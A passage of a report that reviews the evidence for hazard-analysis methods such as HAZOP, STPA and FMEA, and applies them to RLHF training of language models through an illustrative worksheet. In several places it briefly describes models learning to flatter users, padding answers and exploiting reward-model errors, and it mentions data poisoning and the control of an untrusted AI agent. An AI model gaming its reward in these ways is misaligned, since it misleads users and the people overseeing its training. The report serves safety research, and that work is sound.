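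A later comparison in the same line of research suggested that describing a system with written use cases was better for finding operator errors, while diagramming the messages between its components was better for finding internal hazards. A team studying RLHF might similarly overlook problems with raters if it worked only from a diagram of the training software.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared FMEA with STPA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Twenty-one students, in three groups of seven, used the methods to list safety requirements for software. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance. For each method, the students had two hours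 of training and up to two hours of work.

| | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Mean coverage of requirement types | 0.400 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Mean time (minutes) | 88 | 94 | 116 |

All three differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.044. STPA took longest, but its recall per unit of time was still about 10% higher than that of FMEA and 45% higher than that of fault tree analysis. H4U, the slower method in the Poznan experiments, had no such advantage.

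The word "recall" is a little misleading. The three averages add up to exactly 1, as they would if the total counted a requirement once for every method that produced it. In that case, each score is a method's share of all the requirements the students wrote down, and a recall of 0.443 does not mean that STPA missed more than half of the requirements. The coverage scores may also favour STPA, because the researchers took some of their requirement types from a book by Leveson, who invented STPA. The 21 students produced only three group reports for each method.

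*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) found similar results from the two methods in a case study, so STPA's advantage over FMEA is uncertain. Neither comparison included HAZOP or a group working without a method.

Leveson notes that very few scientific studies have compared HAZOP with STPA. The one she considers most useful, by Jamal and colleagues in 2022, examined a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. An experienced team did a HAZOP before the plant opened and recommended 436 actions, but missed that a gas supply valve needed to close when another unit shut down. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team that didn't know about the fire later applied STPA to the original design and found the problem with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

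This is a serious miss for HAZOP, and a relevant one, because the automation lacked a necessary function and no component had to break. But the comparison used a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed the cause of an accident. It gave STPA a chance to find what HAZOP had missed, but gave HAZOP no credit for any accident that the 436 actions prevented.

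## Three robot projects and their counts of deviations

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes three studies that identified causes and consequences of deviations and made recommendations, whereas the students and professionals in Poznan only had to spot deviations. All three studies covered robots that work close to people. MIRAS was a motorised walker that helps elderly patients stand up, walk and sit down. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI were mobile factory robots with an arm.

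Guiochet's method, HAZOP-UML, takes its nodes and parameters from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams that software engineers often draw already. He thinks analysts need the most help choosing parameters, because the whole study depends on them. He uses three kinds of diagram. A use case has preconditions that must hold before it starts, postconditions that must hold when it ends, and invariants that must hold throughout. A sequence diagram lists, in order, the messages that pass between person and robot. These messages can be physical, such as a pull on the handles. A state machine shows the robot's modes and what makes it switch between them.

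Guiochet defined every guideword in advance for each kind of diagram. For example, REVERSE applied to the order of messages means that the messages arrive in the opposite order, and MORE applied to a message's contents means that a value is too high.

### One row from the walking robot

The use case for standing up has nine conditions. One precondition is that the battery holds enough charge to help the patient stand and then sit down again. The deviation under the guideword NO is that the charge is too low but the robot starts lifting anyway. The robot then stops partway, and the patient loses balance or falls. The possible causes are a hardware or software failure or a mistake in the specification. The analyst recommends calculating the worst-case power consumption beforehand and relying on the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. According to a remark, the patient would most probably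 fall back onto the seat.

The next row applies OTHER THAN to the same precondition. The battery has enough charge, but the robot registers too little and does not start. This confuses the patient but does no harm, so the analyst makes no recommendation. Applying six guidewords to nine conditions gives 54 possible deviations for the standing-up operation alone.

Guiochet's definitions would also allow the low-battery row to come under OTHER THAN, which covers a condition that the robot treats as true when it is false. He considers the choice unimportant as long as someone finds the hazard. That is sensible in practice, but it means that counts of which guidewords worked best are only approximate.

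One analyst carries out most of the analysis. Specialists in robotics and medicine check the diagrams, the analyst goes through the deviations alone, a colleague reviews them, and the specialists then discuss the resulting hazards and recommendations. Guiochet argues that this works because the diagrams already contain much of what the specialists know. Pumfrey recommended a similar division of labour after his avionics trial. In *Analyse et justification de la sécurité de systèmes robotiques en interaction physique* (2015), a doctoral thesis based partly on the walking robot, Do Hoang found sequence diagrams particularly useful for talking to doctors.

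Like Pumfrey's team, a HAZOP-UML analyst has to make assumptions when information is missing, but lists them separately for the specialists to confirm. An analyst studying RLHF would probably need a long list, because the people who write the training code are unaware of much of what raters do.

### From 42% to 4%

Guiochet counted a deviation as analysed if the analyst considered it, and as interpreted if it described something possible for that robot. Only some of the interpreted deviations led to a recommendation. The percentages in the table are shares of the deviations analysed.

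| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in use cases | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Deviations analysed | 297 | 317 | 324 |
| Interpreted | 179 (60%) | 134 (42%) | 65 (20%) |
| With a recommendation | 120 (40%) | 72 (23%) | 50 (15%) |
| Messages in sequence diagrams | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Deviations analysed | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Interpreted | 589 (42%) | 163 (24%) | 87 (4%) |
| With a recommendation | 274 (20%) | 85 (13%) | 36 (2%) |
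| Hazards identified | 21 | 16 | 28 |

The share of message deviations that analysts interpreted fell from 42% in PHRIENDS to 4% in SAPHARI. Guiochet does not explain the difference and describes the three projects as nearly equal in complexity.

Some of the difference between the projects' counts comes from how the analysts counted. SAPHARI's totals equal exactly 18 deviations per message and six per condition, which suggests that its analyst counted every combination in a template, whether or not it could apply, whereas the PHRIENDS analyst recorded zero deviations for two guidewords that did not suit the diagrams. But counting methods cannot explain much of the difference, because the number of interpreted deviations per message also fell, from 6.5 to 0.7.

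The type of robot is not an obvious explanation either, since both projects involved a mobile arm in a factory. The remaining possible explanations are the analysts and the diagrams. Each project had a different analyst (an engineer, a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student), so the analyst's effect can't be separated from the project's. The projects differed mostly in which deviations the analyst thought worth interpreting. Once an analyst had interpreted a message deviation, the chance that it led to a recommendation was fairly similar across projects (47% in PHRIENDS, 52% in MIRAS and 41% in SAPHARI).

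An analysis with a low rate can still be good. SAPHARI had the fewest interpreted deviations but the most hazards. Many deviations lead to the same hazard. In the walking-robot project, for example, a fall caused by the robot came up 98 times. An analyst who stops recording new routes to a known hazard will have a low rate without missing any hazards, but the unrecorded routes may need their own safeguards. For example, an analyst of RLHF who had already listed flattery as a hazard because of the raters' instructions might not record that it could also come from the choice of raters. The counts don't rule out that the SAPHARI analyst instead became tired or hurried after the first thousand rows.

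The share of deviations that analysts interpreted varied with the diagram. For the walking robot, they interpreted 42% of the deviations from conditions and 24% of those from messages. Do Hoang reports 385 deviations from the state machine, of which 215 (56%) received an interpretation and 161 led to a recommendation. Guiochet's version of the table labels the 215 as "analysed", which leaves out the 170 that received no interpretation. The rate more than doubled from one diagram to another for the same robot, so estimates of the effort an RLHF study needs should use the whole range if they are based on these figures.

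Guiochet also gives counts by guideword for PHRIENDS. OTHER THAN was the most productive for the contents of messages, with 98 interpretations from 112 deviations, while AS WELL AS produced only two. REVERSE, which here meant that messages came in the reverse order, led to an interpretation for 43 of the 91 messages, despite BSI's doubts about using it on programmable electronics. The order of messages can matter a great deal when one party is a person trying to stand up.

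Some guidewords produced no deviations because the diagrams left out information. The analyst did not use LESS for messages sent too rarely, since no diagram specified how often the robot should send them. The same could easily happen with RLHF. If a diagram shows new preference labels going to the reward model but not how often they should arrive, an analyst has no reason to ask what happens if they arrive too rarely.

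### Under half a month of work

Each study took less than half a person-month, including two or three rounds of updates to the worksheets. The analysts used a spreadsheet and checked it against the diagrams by hand, because Guiochet's team was still developing a dedicated tool. If half a month is about 80 working hours, the SAPHARI analyst spent less than two minutes per deviation on average. Pumfrey's braking-system study had taken about four person-hours per deviation, though that included redesign work.

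Two minutes is hardly enough to investigate a combination, unless it makes no sense and can be dismissed. Guiochet does not say whether the half-month includes drawing the diagrams or the specialists' time. For RLHF, these could easily take longer than filling in the worksheet.

Links between the worksheet and the diagrams save time when the specification changes. The walking robot's specification changed several times, and Do Hoang could trace each change to the rows it affected. Pumfrey's rule would require developers to freeze the pipeline for each analysis, and those who change their training data every week might find tracing the changes easier.

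### A comparison with brainstorming

The walking-robot project also included a preliminary hazard analysis, an early and fairly loose search for hazards. For this analysis, the safety analyst and the project's roboticists held several brainstorming meetings. They found eight of the 16 hazards on the final list, while HAZOP-UML found all 16.

The table shows the eight hazards missed in the meetings, how many times each was recorded in the HAZOP-UML analysis, and how doctors at the project's three hospitals rated the severity of the possible harm.

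| Hazard missed by the preliminary analysis | Times recorded | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Patient falls for a reason other than the robot | 86 | Not rated |
| Patient falls and the alarm is late or absent | 56 | Catastrophic |
| Patient has a physiological problem and the alarm is late or absent | 25 | Critical |
| Robot collides with someone other than the patient | 21 | Critical |
| Robot detects a problem but keeps moving | 8 | Important |
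| Sudden movement injures a patient riding on the robot's seat | 3 | Catastrophic |
| Robot gives frequent false alarms | 3 | Important |
| Robot gets in the way of medical staff | 1 | Minor |

The roboticists thought of most of the ways the machine could hurt the patient directly, but they missed every hazard involving an alarm and both hazards involving other people. Several of the missed hazards were serious. On the doctors' scale, a catastrophic harm kills the patient, and a critical one causes permanent impairment or a life-threatening injury. If red-teamers have similar blind spots, they might think of many ways a model could give a harmful answer but overlook a failure in the system meant to report such answers.

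However, the people designing the walker very likely knew that patients fall over, and may have considered such falls outside the scope of the meetings. When Do Hoang assessed the risks for clinical trials, she left this hazard out because an ordinary walker has it too. She also left out the injury on the seat, because the project did not cover using the robot as a wheelchair. Without these two, the preliminary analysis found eight hazards out of 14.

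A more basic problem with the comparison is that the brainstorming came first. Do Hoang acknowledges that it inevitably influenced HAZOP-UML and that the result may therefore look biased, but replies that guidewords led directly to every hazard the two methods shared. However, someone who already has a list of eight hazards can easily find guidewords that lead to them, so it is almost no evidence in HAZOP-UML's favour that it missed none of the eight.

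The eight additional hazards are better evidence, but they may have come more from the diagrams than from the guidewords. HAZOP-UML started later and used detailed scenarios that covered every intended use of the robot. Guiochet says that modelling these scenarios significantly improved the analysis. His example is the hazard of getting in the way of medical staff, which was found only through the use cases. The roboticists might also have found this hazard if they had gone through the same use cases without guidewords. In the Poznan experiments, where both groups had the same document, guidewords improved accuracy only modestly.

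The comparison also included only one analysis by each method, and the laboratory that developed HAZOP-UML carried it out. An earlier HAZOP-UML study of the robot's first version may have helped the roboticists who brainstormed, though Do Hoang does not say how much of it they knew. After that study, the team recommended adding a seat where tired patients could rest. This safeguard created a new hazard, a patient falling off the seat, which the roboticists identified.

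### Hazards outside the diagrams

There may be more hazards than the 16 that were found. Guiochet concludes that his guidewords are enough to identify all the major hazards, but he bases this on the three projects and had no independent list to check the results against. Zhou, Hanninen and colleagues, in *An Ontological Approach to Hazard Identification for Safety-Critical Systems*, later applied their own method to the same walking robot. The method starts from who or what could be harmed and works back to the situations that could cause the harm. They found 21 types of hazard, including counterparts of all 16 from HAZOP-UML.

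This comparison has the same weakness as the one with brainstorming, but here the weakness works against HAZOP-UML. Zhou and colleagues evaluated their own method on one robot, and the earlier hazards had already been published. Some of their additional types involved chemical harm, but Guiochet had deliberately left general machine hazards such as electrocution and explosion to existing standards. Others involved the robot's surroundings, and HAZOP-UML's omission of these is harder to excuse.

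Guiochet acknowledges that his diagrams and worksheets do not include the conditions in which the robot operates. The same scenario could have different deviations and consequences in poor light, but no row covers lighting. In RLHF, the conditions would include who uses the model and what they use it for. A worksheet might describe every training step correctly and still omit what happens when the users differ from the people who wrote the prompts.

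He recommends using other methods alongside HAZOP-UML, and engineers working on care robots now also combine methods. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) worked out with clinicians how a robot would support patients during breast X-rays, then analysed the process with both SHARD and STPA.

Guiochet thinks the main limit of HAZOP-UML is that turning a finished worksheet into a list of hazards takes expertise. A hazard can appear in a row as the deviation, its effect on the task or its effect in the real world, and the same event may be an effect in one row and a deviation in another. He usually counted only real-world effects as hazards, but made exceptions when two causes needed clearly different treatment, so he listed falls caused by the robot separately from other falls. Zhou and colleagues complain that some entries in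 the list, such as a collision with the patient, are really accidents, with little indication of how they might happen.

An analyst of RLHF would face the same choice, and could record "raters prefer agreeable answers", "the reward model gives flattery a high score" and "a user acts on false reassurance" as three hazards or as one. Listing only the last keeps the list short and readable, but the developers will have to go back to the worksheet to find out what to change.

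## Hazard analyses of machine-learning development

The walking robot's diagrams covered what the robot does in use but not how its engineers built it. To analyse training, a team needs nodes for development steps such as collecting and labelling data. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, included some of these nodes in HILLS, their adaptation of HAZOP for machines that contain a trained model.

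The HILLS paper applies its method to an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers itself in. A camera sends images to a neural network that detects and locates objects, and the vehicle uses the results to plan its path. The project also used reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's movements. This is the part closest to RLHF, but the paper leaves it out for lack of space.

### Three levels of an underwater vehicle

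HILLS divides the system into three levels, and the analysts apply guidewords to each level separately.

| Level | Nodes | A problem found there |
|---|---|---|
| System | User, hardware, data transmission | The camera sends no data and the vehicle wanders |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, data preprocessing, hyperparameter setting, deployment, localisation | Someone mislabels images and the network becomes less accurate |
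| Inside the model | Feature extraction, object detection | The network has too few layers and extracts features imprecisely |

(Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose for training, such as β in RLHF.)

The lifecycle level matters most for RLHF. An analysis of the finished vehicle can list misclassification as a cause of a crash, but it has no node for examining why the network misclassifies. Red-teamers who examine only a finished model face much the same limitation. Qi and colleagues call problems below the system level "latent hazards" because a bad label can't cause an accident until hardware acts on it.

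The HILLS level that covers the inside of the model would be hard to use on a language model. For a large network, HILLS groups the layers into blocks by function, and few people could say what a given block of a language model does. Qi and colleagues let analysts skip this level if they have already dealt with every hazard at the other two.

They also redefined three of the old guidewords for the lifecycle level. PART OF now means an incomplete structure, definition or setting, LESS means a smaller amount of data, and MORE means "a large amount of data". The last is not obviously a deviation, since developers usually want a large amount of data.

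Five guidewords are new:

| Guideword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| WRONG | A setting or value is wrong |
| INVALID | A value or flow of data is invalid, and may conflict with other components |
| INCOMPLETE | A value is incomplete |
| PERTURBED | An outside attacker has altered the data |
| INCAPABLE | Nobody can label some of the data |

INCAPABLE is probably the most useful of these for RLHF, because raters often have to choose between answers they cannot judge. In the underwater vehicle the cause was incomplete data, but a rater may have all the data and lack the time or knowledge to check it. WRONG is less helpful. One of the proposals from the early 1990s had already added it, and, like Pumfrey's "value", it indicates that something is bad but not how.

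### What the rows leave out

These four rows come from the lifecycle level.

| Node | Deviation | Cause | Latent hazard or threat | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Wrong label | A person makes a mistake | Low prediction accuracy | Check the labels, or keep accuracy on critical objects above a set level |
| Labelling | Incapable label | The data is incomplete | Low prediction accuracy | The same two measures |
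| Hyperparameter setting | Wrong setting | A person makes a mistake | Inappropriate hyperparameter | Check the hyperparameter |
| Data collection | Attacked | Someone contaminates the data | Data poisoning | Trace where the data came from |

"Low prediction accuracy" is a reasonable concern when a network has to find a dock, because the predicted location is either right or wrong. It is too vague for RLHF, because a developer cannot tell from the row which misaligned behaviour to expect, such as flattering people or inventing sources.

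Requiring the reward model's accuracy to stay above 95% could also be a misleading safeguard. Suppose that 10% of preference labels are wrong and the rest are perfectly predictable. If the errors are random, even the best reward model will match only 90% of new labels from the same raters. But if the errors all favour answers that flatter the rater, a reward model can learn the pattern and match every new label. The second model is more dangerous, yet it would meet the 95% requirement and the first would not.

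The hyperparameter row is nearly circular, since "inappropriate hyperparameter" only restates that a setting is wrong. An analyst would need to add what the setting does to the model. In RLHF, for example, setting β too low lets the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes.

HILLS tries to follow a deviation from one part of the analysis into another, a step that BSI says teams frequently neglect. If the same guideword appears at two levels, the analysts ask whether the two deviations are connected. For example, "no localisation" at the lifecycle level might explain "no action" at the system level. The choice of guideword therefore matters much more than it did to Guiochet, because a different choice could hide a link. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that experts may pick different words for the same cause, and leave the problem for later work. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram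 that attaches probabilities to causes and effects, but its probabilities are only illustrative.

The vehicle study did not compare guideword analysis with another method or with unstructured review. It shows that analysts can apply guidewords to data collection and labelling, but it provides little evidence that doing so finds hazards they would otherwise miss.

By early 2023 the lead researcher on HILLS had turned to STPA. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) extended STPA's control loops to cover model development and examined the model layer by layer, much as HILLS had. They compared this version, DeepSTPA, with ordinary STPA on an emergency braking system for cars. The HILLS paper had already named STPA as a direction for future work, so the change of method doesn't necessarily mean the researchers found HAZOP inadequate.

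### Training as a production line

Manufacturers use a variant of FMEA called process FMEA, in which analysts start from a step in a production process instead of a broken component and consider how someone could carry out the step badly. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) applied this variant to machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks.

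They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model, and supply a ready-made list of failures and safeguards for each. A team then ranks the failures with a standard formula:

Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each rating usually runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection rating means the failure is hard to notice. A severe, rare failure rated 9, 2 and 8 and a milder, more frequent one rated 4, 6 and 6 both score 144, so a team that sorted by score alone would give them equal priority.

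This method overlaps with HAZOP because its template has a column for guidewords. For data preprocessing, "missing" covers badly handled missing values, "incorrect" covers badly scaled data, and "too little" covers inadequately prepared inputs. Lateness comes up at several steps. For instance, if data collection takes too long, a truck's model may be trained on images from the wrong season. The equivalent in RLHF is a reward model trained on answers the policy no longer produces.

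Some of the safeguards do not fit their failures. The safeguard against delays in importing data is to check the data's quality, which would not reduce the delay. Schmitt and colleagues recommend tuning the settings as a safeguard against choosing the wrong algorithm. They also say that machine-learning experts typically know the safeguards already but use them to fix poor performance, not as part of a planned safety analysis. The template is therefore mainly a way to organise existing knowledge, and a team could complete it without finding anything new.

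None of the eleven steps is labelling, which is a larger gap for RLHF. The listed failure closest to over-optimising a proxy reward is relying too much on a single metric, and it appears only at the step where developers evaluate the finished model. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap by adding a step for constructing "ground truth or reward signals". It also adds an initial step for defining the problem, and gives new criteria for the three ratings because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. It illustrates the additions with autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. The first paper had said that the method still needed a proof of concept, so these applications are progress, though neither involves people comparing a language model's answers.

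### STPA on systems that learn

An STPA begins by identifying losses, which are outcomes that someone affected by the system would find unacceptable. The analysts next work out which conditions could lead to those losses, then draw the control loops and look for unsafe actions.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied hazard analysis to three systems: a linear regression that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning agent that sets insulin doses, and a set of text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. The researchers drew nine control diagrams covering development as well as use, and turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE.

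Many of the controllers in these diagrams are people. In data collection for the sepsis warning, all of them are individuals or teams, including the manager of the hospital's database. The team preparing the data could act unsafely by choosing variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The system is supposed to give a warning before anyone suspects the disease, so a model trained on those variables could look accurate but be of little use. This is a useful finding, but a HAZOP team could have reached it by applying the guideword AS WELL AS to the variables.

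STPA may have had more of an advantage in finding problems between teams. Rismani and colleagues often found missing feedback loops across the three cases. For example, model developers used datasets that another group had collected at another time, and had no channel for reporting problems to that group. RLHF could easily have the same fault if the people who write the raters' instructions never hear how raters interpret them. Analysts using a HAZOP worksheet that lists labelling and reward modelling as separate nodes would have no particular reason to notice this fault.

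The model itself was harder to analyse. Rismani and colleagues point out that developers control a model's architecture and data but not what it learns, which limits how far an analyst can draw a boundary around the model and study what is inside.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) encountered this difficulty with a simulated delivery drone in *RL-STPA*. A single neural network flew the whole mission, so they could not draw its decisions as separate control actions. Instead, they divided the mission by time into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then tested the trained drone on obstacle avoidance under various conditions.

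The drone got past a single tree on every attempt in calm air. Its success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. The researchers recorded 20 flights in each condition they examined closely, so differences of five or ten percentage points are only one or two flights.

In calm flights past one tree, the drone succeeded every time but came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum in its requirements. The success rate alone would not have revealed this violation. Senczyszyn and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training. They also changed the reward to penalise flying too close and added training in wind, but have not yet published the results.

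It is hard to tell how much STPA contributed to these findings. Wind was on a list of disturbances to test, and an engineer could have tested it without listing unsafe actions. The researchers found the failures by running the trained drone, which makes the method closer to systematic red-teaming than to an analysis of training. They asked what the reward and the training conditions had lacked only after the tests.

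Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a chat assistant that recommends outdoor trails. They listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Working through them was harder, and the researchers describe "how quickly the analysis can become unmanageable".

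They designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, no central monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They designed none for the risk that the assistant might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions, a hazard they said they would not have anticipated without the analysis. Language models have made long lists of hazards easy to produce, so a team studying RLHF may spend most of its effort deciding which hazards deserve attention. Researchers are also starting to measure how good such lists are. *SAFARI* (2026) tests language models on real hazard analyses from the car industry.

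*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a published plan for safely using an untrusted AI agent inside an AI company, and concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius did not run an unstructured analysis of the same plan for comparison. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery, judged in hindsight, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

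### Parts or interactions

Mylius also makes the most direct case against HAZOP. He groups it with FMEA as a traditional approach that leaves gaps, and argues that engineers cannot understand failures in a complex system by breaking it into components, because some of the system's properties come from how the components interact. Rismani and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, using the example of a harmful dataset combined with a classifier that satisfies a formal test of fairness. Someone who checks only the classifier will approve it and miss the effect of combining it with the dataset.

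Defenders of HAZOP mostly reply that it is more practical. In the HILLS paper, Qi and colleagues say that HAZOP is relatively easy to conduct and clearer to communicate than STPA, but they cite another paper for this and did not test it themselves. Other studies give mixed evidence. The participants in Poznan needed much less training than Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's students received for STPA, but their task was simpler. At the fertiliser plant, STPA took less effort than HAZOP.

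The objection to splitting systems into parts holds for RLHF, because its stages form a loop. However, STPA's users split systems too. Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the drone's mission into phases, and Rismani and colleagues drew a separate diagram for each of three boundaries in each system. They could miss an interaction that crosses from one diagram to another, just as a HAZOP team can miss one that crosses between nodes.

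The prompts are also more similar than the dispute suggests. STPA analysts ask four questions about every control action, and each question has near equivalents among the HAZOP guidewords.

| STPA's question: could it cause a hazard if the action is... | Nearest guidewords |
|---|---|
| absent? | NO |
| present? | AS WELL AS, OTHER THAN, REVERSE |
| early, late or out of order? | EARLY, LATE, BEFORE, AFTER |
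| too short or too long? | LESS, MORE |

Much of the practical difference lies in the diagram. A row of four boxes for RLHF would not show that the policy's new answers ought to go back to raters for fresh labels. A control diagram should have an arrow for this, and an analyst could see if it was missing. But a HAZOP team can choose its diagram, so it could apply guidewords to the arrows of a control diagram. That would probably answer much of the objection, though it would add rows to the worksheet.

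HAZOP would still lack STPA's other advantage, which is that an analysis can start without a deviation. Even if raters sincerely prefer flattery, an STPA team that had listed "a user acts on false reassurance" as a loss could trace it back to the raters' instructions. Somebody has to think of the loss first, though, and STPA helps less with that than with the later steps. Hong and colleagues got their long list partly by prompting a language model to consider people analysts usually overlook.

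### Guidewords for ethical hazards

Another way to find harm in a system that works as designed is to change what counts as a deviation. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) does this with a family of methods called X-HAZOP. One of these, EHAZOP, applies guidewords to a system's functions and characteristics but measures most deviations against what the user expects. For example, EARLY means that something happens sooner than the user expects. A team might also ask what would follow if a robot had less autonomy than the user expects.

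Five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis tried a guideword hazard analysis on Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. The guideword MORE led them to identify loss of privacy, addiction to the robot and erosion of the user's confidence, among other hazards. OPPOSITE led them to identify loss of trust and deception. Erosion of confidence was one of two hazards missing from the usual published lists. They found these hazards even though they ran out of time before trying every guideword on every part of the robot.

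The participants believed that they would have missed some of the hazards without the method, but there was no comparison group, and Menon and Rainer draw no statistical conclusions. All the participants thought the discussion after the guidewords was the most useful part, which agrees with Pumfrey's earlier findings with avionics engineers. The guidewords still need some work. REVERSE nearly duplicates OPPOSITE, and it refers to the "writer's assumed intent", a phrase apparently left over from a related method for critiquing fiction.

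For RLHF, measuring deviations from users' expectations would help identify some hazards that measuring against the design intent misses. If a user expects an honest opinion and receives flattery, that is a deviation, even if the reward model ranked the answers exactly as the raters would. This approach would not flag flattery given to a user who expects it, though that user may come to more harm. A team would probably need to consider both users' expectations and their interests, and the interests are much harder to write down.

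### The method has not reached RLHF

As of December 2026, no HAZOP of an RLHF pipeline appears to have been published. AI companies may have done one privately, but Mylius found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mentioned only unstructured ways to identify hazards, such as workshops and discussions with experts. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP, with a short general definition, among risk-management strategies for systems built on language models.

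*SEAL*, the nearest work on preference data, measures errors in reward models directly, without guidewords. It sorts the features of answers into those that developers want to reward and "spoiler" features that they do not, then uses regression to estimate how much each feature affects the score. In tests using a public set of preference data from Anthropic and open-source reward models, the scores were notably sensitive to spoiler features. In the parts of the data where language models, acting as labellers, disagreed with the human preference, the reward models failed to match the human preference 26% of the time.

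A spoiler feature is an AS WELL AS deviation, because the reward model scores something extra in addition to what the developers wanted. A HAZOP team could suggest which extra features to look for, including some that nobody has measured, and a regression like SEAL's could show whether the reward model rewards them.

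## A worked analysis of the four stages of training

The worksheet below is an illustration written for this report. No HAZOP team produced it, and it doesn't describe any particular company's pipeline. The causes it lists come mostly from published accounts of how developers run RLHF. Some rows match failures that were already publicly known, so the worksheet can't show that guidewords would have predicted them.

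Companies' own accounts have become vaguer over time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors who passed a screening test, received detailed written instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no further information on how OpenAI chose prompts or filtered preference data for GPT-4 and later work. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that outsiders normally never see the instructions a developer agrees with its data vendor. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT but then deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy.

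*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), written for practitioners, gives more recent figures. A developer might collect 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, generate four to eight answers to each, and end up with 100,000 to 500,000 labelled pairs. Three raters judge each pair, at $2 to $5 a comparison.

### Intents and parameters

An outsider can write only a generic intent for each stage. A developer's own team could be more exact, and should be.

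| Stage | Design intent | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gather prompts like those users will send, with several answers to each from the policy that developers are about to train | Prompt mix; answers per prompt; source of the answers; age of the data |
| Preference labelling | Record which answer a careful rater would choose under the instructions | Rater instructions; agreement between raters; time per comparison; direction of the label |
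| Reward modelling | Rank new answers as the raters would, and combine that score with any other signals | Passes through the labels; features that raise the score; signals combined; weights of the signals |
| Fine-tuning | Make high-scoring answers more likely while keeping the policy close to its starting point | Sign of the reward; distance from the starting policy; number of steps; timing relative to the reward model |

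SHARD first checks whether the intended operation is itself safe. The labelling intent does badly on this check, because careful raters who sincerely prefer flattery would satisfy that intent.

The choice of 16 parameters is partly arbitrary. Another team might add the raters' pay or the countries they live in, and each extra parameter would add eleven rows.

### The worksheet

These are 16 of the 176 possible rows. Detection has its own column because a safeguard that acts on a fault is useless if nobody can detect the fault.

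| Parameter | Guideword | Cause | Consequence | Detection | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mix | OTHER THAN | Prompts come from people trying out the model on a test page | The reward model has seen few of the personal questions that users later ask | Compare the topics of training prompts and users' conversations | Set a quota for each topic |
| Prompt mix | REVERSE | No clear meaning | – | – | – |
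| Answers per prompt | NO | The program that generates answers crashes | No hazard: raters have nothing to compare and work stops | Obvious at once | None needed |
| Source of the answers | OTHER THAN | Developers use other models' answers for variety | The reward model learns little about the policy's own faults | Test it on pairs that the policy wrote | Set a minimum share for the policy's own answers |
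| Rater instructions | LATE | Developers settle the wording after labelling has begun | The labels mix two definitions of "better" | Store the version of the instructions with each label | Discard or relabel early batches |
| Agreement between raters | MORE | A filter drops every pair on which raters disagree | The reward model never learns which choices divide people | Count the dropped pairs by topic | Keep split votes |
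| Time per comparison | LESS | Raters earn a fee per item, or the answers are too long to check | Raters favour whatever looks good at a glance | Mix in pairs with known errors | Pay by the hour and send hard topics to experts |
| Time per comparison | MORE | Raters are unusually careful | No hazard: the labels cost more | Check the vendor's bill | None needed |
| Time per comparison | NO | A language model writes the labels | The reward reproduces that model's tastes | Compare its labels with people's | Keep a test set that people labelled |
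| Direction of the label | REVERSE | Software reads the rating scale backwards | The reward model gives worse answers higher scores | Mix in pairs with an obvious winner | Halt the run if the obvious winners lose |
| Features that raise the score | AS WELL AS | Raters tend to pick longer answers | The policy pads its answers | Measure the correlation between length and score | Penalise length |
| Signals combined | AS WELL AS | Developers add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The policy learns to please users at the expense of accuracy | Test for flattery with and without the new signal | Make passing that test a condition of release |
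| Weights of the signals | LESS | New signals dilute an old one | Behaviour that the old signal discouraged returns | Measure each signal's share of the total reward | Set a minimum share |
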